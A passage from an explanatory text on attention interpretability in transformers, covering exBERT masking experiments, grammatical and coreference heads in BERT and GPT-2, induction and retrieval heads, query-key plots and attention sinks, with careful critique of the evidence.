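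Hao and colleagues ranked heads by their highest cell score, averaged over 200 texts. BERT's accuracy collapsed when they removed the two top-ranked heads from every layer, but the model still performed well when they kept only two heads per layer. Removing heads ranked by average attention weight had a much smaller effect.

The value of this comparison depends on how attention is averaged. Every row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so the plain average over a whole matrix of n tokens is 1/n for every head. That average can't rank heads, so it would be an easy baseline to beat. Michel and colleagues' score is a harder test, and the two methods performed about equally well over most of the range. With only 10% of the heads left on a task with three possible answers, BERT reached roughly 60% accuracy with Hao and colleagues' ranking and 40% with Michel and colleagues'.

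Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models*, built this kind of ranking into a viewer. Its grid has a row for each layer and a column for each head, with stronger colours for heads that are more important on average over a dataset. Clicking a cell displays that head's attention on a text. BertViz's model view has a similar grid, but its thumbnails show the shape of each head's attention pattern on a single input rather than the head's importance.

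Li and colleagues measured the importance of heads in an English-to-Chinese translation model with six layers of eight heads. Only a few heads stood out in both the encoder and the decoder. The important encoder heads attended either to nearby tokens or to tokens with a similar meaning. In GPT-2 Large, which they used to answer multiple-choice questions, three of the five most important heads were in the first layer. These case studies didn't include a controlled test, so they don't establish that people understand a model better when they start from the important heads.

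Li and colleagues also add up the cell scores over the heads, which gives a different kind of aggregated view, in which each head contributes according to its effect on the output instead of its raw attention. In one example, GPT-2 Large was given a question about what a person who tends to postpone work must do to finish on time. It chose "antedate" over the correct "hasten". The combined score was high between "postpone" and "antedate" but low between "postpone" and "hasten". Li and colleagues suggest that the model was matching words with related meanings.

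Which heads rank as important depends on the task and the score. Hao and colleagues found that BERT's important heads were similar across three datasets about how two sentences relate, but different for a dataset of film reviews. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) compares a gradient-based importance score with one that also accounts for how concentrated each head's attention is. Removing heads by the gradient-based score took out most of the heads in the lower layers, whereas the combined score removed heads from all depths. A user could therefore be directed to quite different layers depending on which score is used to colour a grid of heads.

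Some newer viewers let the user switch between criteria. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the AI company Anthropic, plots every head as a point and lets the user choose what each axis measures. One option is the induction score. If a text contains A B and later A again, the score measures how strongly a head attends from the second A back to B. Heads at the extremes are good candidates for a closer look, but the score only counts exact repetitions. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words by sound or meaning, which the score misses.

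### What [MASK] replacement does to the weights

exBERT lets the user click on a word to replace it with [MASK] and then runs the model again. The change spreads through the attention matrices in three steps:

1. The position gets the embedding of [MASK] instead of that of the word. In the first layer, every head computes a new query, key and value there.
2. The new query changes the row of that token, and the new key changes its column. Because of softmax, the other weights in every row change too.
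3. The other tokens take in some of the new value. From the second layer on, their own queries and keys can differ, and so can every cell of every matrix.

In the running example, suppose that head a belongs to the first layer and the user masks "dogs". If the key of [MASK] has a dot product of 0 with the query of "chase", the exponentials in the row become 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the weights become 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40. The weight on [SEP] rises from 0.10 to 0.40 although its score has not changed. A curve may therefore thicken after masking only because the score at the masked position has dropped.

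Masking a word also differs from removing it, because [MASK] still occupies a position and receives a weight of 0.20 in this example. If the attention mask blocked that position, the remaining weights in the row would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

BERT is well suited to this experiment because [MASK] appeared constantly in its training. But masking a word changes the task. The word's embedding would already contain information about it, such as whether it is usually a verb, which BERT now has to infer from the context. The experiment therefore shows how BERT fills a gap, which may differ from how it processes the original sentence.

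GPT-2 has no [MASK] token, so exBERT doesn't offer its masking control for that model, but users can still change the input by swapping a word. In the sentence about a man who visited the nurse, Hoover and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "doctor". GPT-2 had preferred "her" after "told", but it now gave "him" a probability of 68% and "her" only 18%. The attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences, despite this large change in the output.

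### The masked "escape"

The main case study of exBERT combines masking with a search for similar words. Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" in the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her ..." to find the layer at which BERT identifies the missing word as a verb.

Attention curves can't show this, because the information is in the vector at the masked position. exBERT therefore compares that vector with vectors whose words are known. Hoover and colleagues labelled every token in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* with its part of speech and grammatical role, ran the text through BERT, and stored the vectors from every layer. When the user selects a token, exBERT finds the 50 stored tokens from the same layer whose vectors point in the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity. Bar charts show the labels of these matches and of the tokens they attend to most.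 If most of the matches are verbs, the vector at the masked position presumably encodes something verb-like.

At layer 1, the matches for the masked token were mainly punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". These are the most common tokens in English, so Hoover and colleagues conclude that the masked token's vector didn't yet contain meaningful linguistic information. The masked token also attended most to itself in this layer.

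A second kind of search works on heads. exBERT takes the output of each head at the selected token before the output projection, scales it to a length of 1, and joins the outputs of all the layer's heads end to end. To search by only some of the heads, it sets the others to zero in the query. If the user selects k of the n heads, the similarity to a stored token works out as

similarity = (1 / √(kn)) Σ_{h∈H} cos(u_h, v_h)

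where u_h and v_h are the outputs of head h at the selected token and the stored token. The factor in front is the same for all stored tokens, so the search ranks them by their average similarity over the selected heads. Each head has an equal say, even if its output is so small that it barely affects the model. This also means that a group of heads such as 5-[6,9] has two meanings in exBERT. In the drawing it is a sum of attention weights, but in the search it is a comparison of outputs, which depend on the value vectors too.

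The 2019 preprint and the 2020 paper both report this experiment, with different results.

| | 2019 preprint | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | BERT-base, case-sensitive version |
| Numbering | Layers and heads start at 0 | Heads seem to start at 1 |
| Search by the token's vector | Some verb matches at layer 5, clearly a verb at layer 6 | Not related to verbs at layer 6, clearly a verb by layer 9 |
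| Search by the heads | Verbs already at layer 5 | Verbs well before they appear in the token's vector |
| Head 5-3 | Mainly finds the main word of the sentence | Attends from the masked verb to the "to" before it |

The 2020 paper doesn't state how it numbers heads, but its examples imply that the count starts at 1. The preprint's 4-[0,3,9] becomes 4-[1,3,9], and the paper mentions a head 5-12 in a model with 12 heads per layer, which couldn't exist if the count started at 0. If the layers also start at 1, the preprint's layer 6 is the paper's layer 7, and the two results could agree. The paper doesn't confirm this, and the two versions may have used different models, so it is safer to treat the results as separate. Both show that the heads pick up the verb pattern earlier than the token's vector does.

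The preprint reports that the later layers refined BERT's predictions, with some confusion between verbs and prepositions. At the last layer, BERT predicted verbs such as "pass", "mar", "see", "hear" and "breathe".

### A pattern in two heads but in neither alone

Hoover and colleagues also report in the preprint that a group of heads can detect a grammatical relation that none of its members detects alone. The relation is the direct object, here "din", which the girl wants to escape. When they searched with all of layer 5's heads, 18 of the 50 matches attended most to a direct object. Searching with one head at a time, they found none that detected direct objects.

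The heads that attended most to "din" were 5-[0,4,5,7,8,9], but selecting them mostly found objects of prepositions rather than direct objects. Further trials led to 5-[6,9], which did find direct objects, although it sometimes confused them with determiners. Selecting only the heads with the thickest curves to "din" would have missed this combination, because head 6 was not among them. By itself, head 6 found auxiliary words such as the "to" in "to escape".

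If this result holds, it is a good argument for letting users combine heads, since a user who inspects them one by one would never see the pattern. But the evidence is thin. A layer with 12 heads has 66 possible pairs and 4,095 possible groups, and someone who tries enough of them is likely to find one that matches a given pattern by chance. Hoover and colleagues found the pair by exploring a single sentence, and the preprint reports no test of it on other sentences. It is also hard to judge 18 out of 50 without knowing how often tokens in the corpus attend most to a direct object anyway.

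In their 2020 paper, Hoover and colleagues caution that the few neighbours exBERT summarises for one token at a time don't necessarily reveal how a head or a vector behaves in general. They recommend using the tool to narrow down hypotheses, then testing those statistically on a larger scale. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps to compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at a wider range of texts and found that the same head also connected the two parts of split words and of years such as 1776.

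## Which patterns do the views reveal, and do they hold beyond one sentence?

An attention view shows one text at a time. If a heavy curve runs from a verb to its object, the head may be following the grammar, or it may be attending two words ahead, where the object happened to be. To find out which, researchers run the model on a large corpus of texts and count how often the pattern appears. They then compare that count with how often a simple rule based on position would pick the right word.

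A count like this can establish that a head usually shows a pattern, but testing whether the model uses that pattern requires an experiment such as ablation.

### Neighbouring tokens and broad attention

The simplest patterns depend on position, such as the parallel lines that rise one step in a previous-token head and drop one step in a next-token head. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages and averaged each head's weights. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token. Most heads gave little weight to the current token.

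GPT-2 can't have next-token heads because of its attention mask, but it does have previous-token heads. For each GPT-2 head, Vig and Belinkov measured how much the weights change from one text to another:

Variability = Σ |A_ij − Ā_ij| / (2 Σ A_ij)

Ā_ij is the head's average weight from position i to position j. Both sums run over the first ten tokens of every sentence and exclude attention to the first token, which receives weight by default in many heads. A variability of 0 means the head has the same pattern on every text. Layer 4, head 11, the previous-token head from Vig's drawings, had a variability of 0.004, so its pattern in "The quick, brown fox" is very close to its pattern in other texts.

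A broad head appears as many faint lines from every token. Clark and colleagues found such heads mostly in BERT's lower layers, where they typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single word. Their output is close to a plain average over the sentence. Attention from [CLS] is also broad in the last layer, with an entropy of 3.89, equal to that of an even split over about 49 tokens. This fits BERT's training, which used the [CLS] vector to judge whether the second passage followed the first.

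Vig and Belinkov found many broad heads in the first two layers of GPT-2. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in Gemma-3-4B, a much newer model, but bases this on looking at attention maps, not on a count.

### Heads that follow grammar

To test whether heads track grammar, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a simple classifier. For a given word, the head's prediction is the word that receives the most attention, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. They compared the predictions with annotators' links between each word and the word it depends on in *Wall Street Journal* articles. In "dogs chase cats", for example, both nouns depend on the verb.

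They tested every head in both directions, from the dependent word to the word that governs it and the reverse. Their baseline was the best fixed offset for each relation, such as always choosing the word to the right. The table lists some of the relations, with invented examples.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy of head | Accuracy of fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" and "cats" | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
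| Direct object | "cats" and "chase" | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary | "were" and "chased" | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive | "their" and "cats" | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | "in" and "town" | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject | "dogs" and "chase" | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | "dog" and "food" | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Verb particle | "gave" and "up" | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
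| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The difference between the last two columns matters more than the accuracy itself. Head 6-7 finds 99.1% of verb particles, but always choosing the word to the left finds 91.4%. Head 4-10 does no better than a fixed offset on nouns that modify nouns. The results for determiners and direct objects are much stronger evidence, since no fixed offset comes within 40 points of the head's accuracy. Clark and colleagues picked the best of 144 heads for each relation, which favours the heads a little but couldn't produce gaps this large.

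In nearly all of these relations, the dependent word attends to the word that governs it. The heavy curve for head 8-10 therefore runs from the object to the verb, the reverse of head b in the running example. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because each word depends on only one other word, whereas a verb can have several dependents. Prepositions are the exception, as they attend to their objects.

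No single head covers grammar as a whole. The best one finds 34.5% of all links, only 8 points more than always choosing the word to the right. To see how much the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a weighted combination of them:

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σ_h (w_h A_ij^(h) + u_h A_ji^(h)))

Here p(i | j) is the probability that word j depends on word i, and w_h and u_h are learned factors for the two directions of attention in head h. In a second version, the factors also depended on the two words, so the determiner head could count for more when one of them was "the". This version linked 77% of words correctly.

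Some of that accuracy could come from training the classifier or from the word information it receives. Clark and colleagues therefore trained the same classifier on attention from a BERT model with random weights above its embeddings, and the classifier performed substantially worse. The trained attention matrices contain grammatical information, but an exBERT user would need to know the factors the classifier learned to see most of it.

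### Heads that link mentions of the same thing

Coreference links expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as "the nurse" and "she". Its curves are usually longer than those for grammar, and a fixed offset is a poor baseline. Using documents cut to 128 tokens, Clark and colleagues tested whether the main word of a later mention attends most to the main word of an earlier one.

| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Proper names | Other nouns |
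|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Rules for matching words, number, gender and person | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Head 5-4 | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

Head 5-4 does more than match identical words. Its advantage over word matching is largest for ordinary nouns, at 18 points, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it can also match synonyms. But it is wrong about a third of the time, so a single heavy curve in this head isn't reliable evidence that two expressions refer to the same thing.

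### Grammar and distance in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov measured dependency alignment in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Dependency alignment is the share of a head's attention that connects grammatically linked tokens. Unlike Clark and colleagues' test, which uses only the largest value in each row, it counts all of the attention weight. Alignment was highest in the middle layers.

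Head 4-11 had the highest alignment, at 0.42. It is the previous-token head, and its pattern hardly changes with the text. In the same corpus, 42% of neighbouring token pairs are grammatically linked, so position alone explains the result.

Distance also complicates the comparison between layers. Neighbouring tokens have a 42% chance of being grammatically linked, but the chance falls to 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. Across heads, alignment and average attention distance had a correlation of −0.73, and layers 2 to 4 had both the shortest distances and the highest alignment. Vig and Belinkov compared alignment with the share of all token pairs that are linked, regardless of distance. A baseline matched to each head's attention distances would show how much of the peak in the middle layers reflects grammar.

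The counts for parts of speech depend less on distance. Layer 9, head 0 directed 43% of its attention to nouns, while the average head directed 21%. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head directed more than twice the average head's share of attention to that part of speech. The five heads that attended most to determiners were all in the first four layers, and the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three.

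Vig and Belinkov searched 100,000 sentences for the largest individual attention weights in each head, to see what each head responds to. In layer 10, head 10, these weights ran from the letters of an acronym to the phrase it stands for, as in "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)". In layer 11, head 2, they ran from a comma to the place name before it, which could help the model predict the state or country that follows. These examples show what a head responds to most strongly, which may differ from what it usually does. Vig and Belinkov note that most heads picked up several types of pattern.

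### Five recurring shapes in BERT

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted whole attention matrices by shape instead of testing for one relation at a time. They described five types, which translate into curves as follows.

| Type | In a heat map | As curves |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | One or a few dark columns | Fans that converge on a few tokens, mostly [CLS] and [SEP] |
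| Diagonal | A dark line next to the diagonal | Parallel lines to the previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | Both of these | Fans and parallel lines together |
| Block | Two dark squares | Two separate bundles, one within each sentence |
| Heterogeneous | No fixed shape | Different for every text |

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 matrices by hand and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier scored 0.86 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. They then used it to label BERT's attention on up to 1,000 examples from each of several language tasks. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports the same five types from a separate inspection.

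The heterogeneous type ranged from 32% of matrices on a paraphrase task to 61% on a duplicate-question task. Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on the share of heads that could contain meaningful linguistic structure, because the other types mostly reflect position, special tokens or sentence boundaries. Heads that link one sentence to the other, which appear as a cross-hatch in BertViz, would also fall under the heterogeneous type, so the counts don't measure how common they are.

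The patterns also persisted in most of the model after further training. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks, the last two layers changed the most for six of the tasks.

Kovaleva and colleagues' search for links of meaning was less conclusive. They used 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database in which annotators have marked who does or feels what, and excluded links between neighbouring words. For each head, they took the largest attention weight on a marked link in each sentence and averaged these weights across sentences. Two of the 144 heads had the highest averages, 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both connect "agitated" to "he". Their averages are above the 99th percentile of all heads, but one or two of any 144 heads will always be in the top 1%. Kovaleva and colleagues call the evidence limited, and a comparison with unmarked word pairs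 at the same distances would have made it stronger.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text: in A B ... A, it attends from the second A back to B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the first A. It adds information about A to the residual stream at B.
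2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second A. The key at B matches it, because B's vector now contains the information that A came before.
3. The induction head gives B a large weight and copies information about B to the position of the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

In a head view of the later layer, a heavy curve runs from the second A up to B, not to the first A. The same drawing can't show the curve from step 1 because that curve belongs to another layer. If a passage of 25 tokens is repeated, the induction head's curves are parallel and each rise 24 rows. A previous-token head also produces parallel curves, but they rise only one row.

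To measure the pattern, Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times and add a start token. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight from a token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. They average the score over 10 such sequences. No grammar or meaning connects random tokens, so a high score can come only from the repetition. A head that spread its attention evenly over a sequence of this length would score at most a few hundredths.

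The paper's appendix has "preceded" where the definition requires "followed". The version in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) is unambiguous. If the random tokens are r_1, r_2, ... and their repeats are r'_1, r'_2, ..., the score uses the attention weight from r'_i to r_(i+1).

Olsson and colleagues also require the head to copy, meaning that its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. Attention views can't show this because it depends on the value vectors. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the prefix-matching score alone is the better way to identify these heads, because almost all heads seem to copy to some extent.

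Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads, which fits the idea that these heads need two layers.

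In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". After induction heads formed, the model was better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the "Potter" in "Mrs Potter".

Olsson and colleagues point out that the two changes may happen together because the model is learning to combine layers at that time, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. They have causal evidence only for small models, and describe the evidence for large ones as mainly correlational.

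Vig and Belinkov may have found such a head in GPT-2 three years earlier. Layer 5, head 1 had the longest average attention distance of all heads, at 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies. It focused on individual words in repeated phrases. They didn't test it on random sequences, so its attention could also depend on the content of the phrases.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy an answer out of a long document. They hid a short sentence, called the needle, in an unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. While the model writes its answer, a head retrieves a token if two conditions hold:

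- The token with the largest weight in the head's current row lies in the needle.
- The model produces the same token as its next output.

In a token-to-token view, this appears as a heavy curve from the end of the text back to the word the model is about to write. Induction heads produce a similar curve, but they depend on an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas the needle only has to match the question's content.

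If g_h is the set of tokens that head h retrieves and k the set of tokens in the needle, then

retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

A head that retrieves 9 tokens of a 10-token needle has a score of 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths of up to 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions per length. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

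About 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold in every model family tested, while 45% to 73% never retrieved anything. In versions adapted to long texts, 12 heads in Llama 2 and 36 in Yi retrieved at least one token in every test. Weaker heads responded only to some parts of a needle, such as "in Dolores Park", so a user who tried a single document would miss some of these heads.

The scores also remained stable when developers trained a model further. They had a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and its variants for chat or longer texts, but below 0.1 between models from different families. A head's number in one family therefore doesn't help find heads of this type in another, although both families contain them. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still starts from the same test.

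The retrieval score is stricter than a count of attention weights because it also requires the output to match the attended word. A match still doesn't establish that the head caused the output, since other heads may attend to the same word at the same time. Wu and colleagues tested for causation in a separate experiment by disabling heads.

### Plotting queries and keys from many texts

These counts all require the researcher to know which pattern to look for. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a head's behaviour on many texts at once, without the researcher having to choose a pattern first. It draws the queries and keys as points because curves for hundreds of sentences would be unreadable.

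The tool runs 200 sentences through the model and collects each head's queries and keys, about 10,000 vectors per head. It then reduces each vector from 64 numbers to two or three, the coordinates of a point. Ideally, a query and a key with a high dot product lie close together, because the query's token would attend strongly to the key's token if both were in the same sentence.

Raw queries and keys often form two separate clouds, so AttentionViz first adjusts them in two ways that don't change any attention weight. It adds the same vector v to every key of a head, to bring the two clouds together:

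q_i · (k_j + v) = q_i · k_j + q_i · v

The last term is the same for every attended token j, so the weights in row i don't change. AttentionViz also multiplies all queries by a number c and divides all keys by c, which leaves the dot products unchanged. It chooses c so that distance best reflects the dot product, giving more importance to nearby pairs.

After these adjustments, the average correlation between distance and dot product on one dataset was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. At −1, a shorter distance would always go with a higher dot product, so distance is a good guide to the dot product in BERT and a weaker one in GPT-2.

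Several shapes in the plots correspond to known attention patterns. The points for BERT's layer 3, head 9 form a spiral, with early tokens on the outside and later ones towards the centre. In the individual sentences that Yeh and colleagues opened, each token attended to the next one. Heads whose points form many small clumps also attend according to position. In heads where the queries and keys of similar words lie together regardless of position, tokens tend to attend to themselves and to other occurrences of the same word.

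The shapes were similar across datasets, except that some later heads in BERT formed layered bands on sentence pairs used for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. In layer 8, head 9, most attention went to the beginning, middle and end of the text, and most tokens attended within their own sentence. Plots of single sentences would not have revealed this pattern, so even 200 texts of one type can give an incomplete picture of a head.

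Yeh and colleagues interviewed an expert who doubted whether the shapes could be trusted, because t-SNE and UMAP, two of the methods for reducing the vectors' dimensions, distort distances. AttentionViz lets the user click on a point to see the curves for that sentence, which helps to check a single case, but a claim about how often the pattern occurs still requires a count.

### Classifying heads automatically

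Recent studies increasingly classify heads automatically. The simplest method computes a few scores for each head and applies thresholds. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) applied this method to the 192 heads of a model with multi-head latent attention, a design that computes keys and values from one compressed vector per token. Previous-token heads appeared in layers 1 to 5, while all five induction heads were in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared compressed vector forces the induction heads into the same layer. This is at best a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from five heads in one model, tested on 50 short passages from children's stories.

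Such labels depend on the inputs and on the exact definition of the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled 1,088 heads from several models, then repeated the labelling on new samples of inputs for the same task. Only 77% to 87% of heads kept their label. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* suggests more stability than this, with heads keeping their pattern whatever the input.

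In a sequence A B ... A, the study's induction score measures the weight from the second A to the first, whereas Olsson and colleagues measure the weight from the second A to B. Measuring the weight on B instead left the labels of 86.9% of heads unchanged. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because between 35% and 63% of the heads attended mainly to the first token of the text, and the choice between A and B would rarely change their labels.

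Clustering groups heads by similarity without fixed thresholds. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applied it to ESM-C, a transformer that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. Among the heads involved in detecting repeated stretches, it found 62 that attend at fixed distances, 28 that favour certain amino acids and 12 induction heads. ESM-C attends in both directions, so its induction heads link each copy of a repeat to the other. The researchers chose three clusters after seeing three patterns by eye, so the number of groups isn't an independent finding.

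Other programs treat attention matrices as images. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) uses this approach to classify text that a model has memorised, and observes that adding tokens to a repeated sequence shifts the diagonal line in the matrix without otherwise changing it. Image classifiers suit this data because they can recognise a shape wherever it appears.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) collected 72 million attention matrices from three sizes of StarCoder2, a language model for program code. They hid half of each matrix and trained an image model, without any labels, to fill in the hidden half. The model learned the faint parts of a pattern only after the researchers replaced the weights with their logarithms, because a few large weights otherwise dominated. Large weights can obscure the faint parts of ordinary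 attention curves in the same way.

An image model trained on matrices from one size of StarCoder2 could also reconstruct those from the other sizes, with errors at most about 40% higher. This suggests that similar shapes recur across the three models, though all three belong to one family and Katzy and colleagues tested them only on code. They could also predict from the patterns whether StarCoder2 would complete a line correctly, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. The patterns therefore contain some information about the output, but predicting the output from them doesn't show whether they produced it.

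Knowing what a head normally does with the same words would also help someone looking at a single text. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculate this baseline by averaging a head's attention from one vocabulary entry to another over a corpus. They then measure how far the head's output on a particular text departs from what the baseline predicts. Heads with large departures included known induction heads, as well as heads that follow position or content.

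Early in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, Adler and colleagues could replace every head with its average with almost no change in the loss on real text. The losses with and without this replacement began to differ around the time that induction heads appeared. Before then, a heavy curve between two words would mostly have reflected how the head treats that pair of words in any text.

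## Why do so many curves run to the first token or a separator?

In many heads, the heaviest curve from nearly every token runs to the same token, so the head view shows a fan. In BERT this token is usually [SEP] or [CLS], and in GPT-2 and most later language models it is the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, stresses that a sink must receive attention out of proportion to its content, not just high attention. A verb that many words attend to because they depend on it is therefore not a sink.

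The usual explanation is that softmax makes every row sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing to do. A head that links objects to their verbs, for example, has nothing to link at the word "the". Spreading the weight evenly would mix a little of every word into "the", while putting nearly all of it on one token with a very small value vector adds almost nothing. Head c of the running example, with 0.95 on [SEP], may be idle in this way.

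### BERT's attention to [SEP]

Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base goes to [SEP]. Most of their passages had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so [SEP] would have received about 1.6% if attention were spread evenly. Heads in early layers favoured [CLS], and heads in late layers favoured periods and commas. The version of BERT that ignores capital letters had a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

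Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. For example, in head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another possibility is that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. In that case, it should attend broadly to the words of the passage, but they found that more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP].

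To test this, Clark and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect. This supports the no-op explanation, but the calculation treats each weight as if it could change alone. In a real row, attention taken from [SEP] has to go to other tokens, whose content may matter a great deal. The result suggests that BERT makes little use of the content of [SEP] in these layers, but it doesn't show that [SEP] could be deleted without harm.

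The pattern also depends on the input. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) reports that [CLS] and [SEP] receive very little attention when BERT reads program code. When it reads ordinary language, their average share of attention ranges from 0 to 0.6, depending on the layer.

### What happens when a model loses its sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while working on a memory problem. A model that writes a long text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which take up more and more memory. To limit this, Xiao and colleagues tried keeping only the most recent ones, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model that always guessed evenly among k tokens would have a perplexity of k.

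| Keys and values kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Four tokens from the start of a book can hold little information about a passage tens of thousands of tokens later, and replacing them with four line breaks worked almost as well. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning. They suggest that sinks form at the start because every later token can attend to the first ones, which makes it easy for the model to learn to use them as sinks.

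Losing a sink can do so much damage because softmax makes the remaining weights in the row sum to 1. If a sink has 0.95 of the weight, removing it multiplies every other weight by 20. A head that was adding almost nothing then adds a mixture of other tokens at full strength. In Llama-2-7B, the first token often received more than half of the attention from a token 4,096 positions into the text, in every layer except the bottom two. The damage varied between models. With 2,048 stored tokens, dropping the first one raised perplexity from about 15 to 460 in MPT-7B, but only from 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B.

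### How a token attracts so much attention

A sink needs a key that scores highly with almost any query. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces this to a few enormous numbers in the residual stream, called massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 numbers at a given layer are this large, and the largest is around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. In this model they appear at the first token and at the first period or line break, and attention concentrates on these tokens from the next layer onwards. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, they appear only at the first token.

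Sun and colleagues then changed these numbers where they first appear. Setting the four to zero in Llama-2-7B made perplexity too large to measure and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over other texts made almost no difference, so the model depends on these numbers but not on how they vary between texts. They also found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector at every position. In their account, a head that attends to a sink adds a constant, called a bias, rather than nothing.

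*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) follows Llama-2-7B layer by layer and finds that the length of the first token's vector and the attention to that token jump at the same layer, around layer 2. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the cause one step earlier. They report that a single number in the input to one feedforward network, at a position fixed for each model, controls whether massive activations appear.

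Massive activations may be how sinks usually form, but they don't seem to be required. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that can scale down its value vectors. Its largest activations averaged 125, compared with 1,053 in an ordinary model, but the first token still received 30% of the attention, down from 47%.

### When sinks appear in training

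*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink on texts of 64 tokens. The share is still 91% on random tokens, but it falls to 0% when the text is one token repeated, because every position then has the same vector and no token can stand out.

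Gu and colleagues also trained small models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became stronger afterwards. They didn't appear when the models had much less training data. When every training text had the same fixed token in second or third place, the sink moved there, so a sink doesn't have to be at the first position.

Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by changing the attention formula. One alternative used the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Dividing the numbers in a row by their total makes the row sum to 1, as with softmax.

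| Attention formula | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the row total | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.44% | 3.70 |

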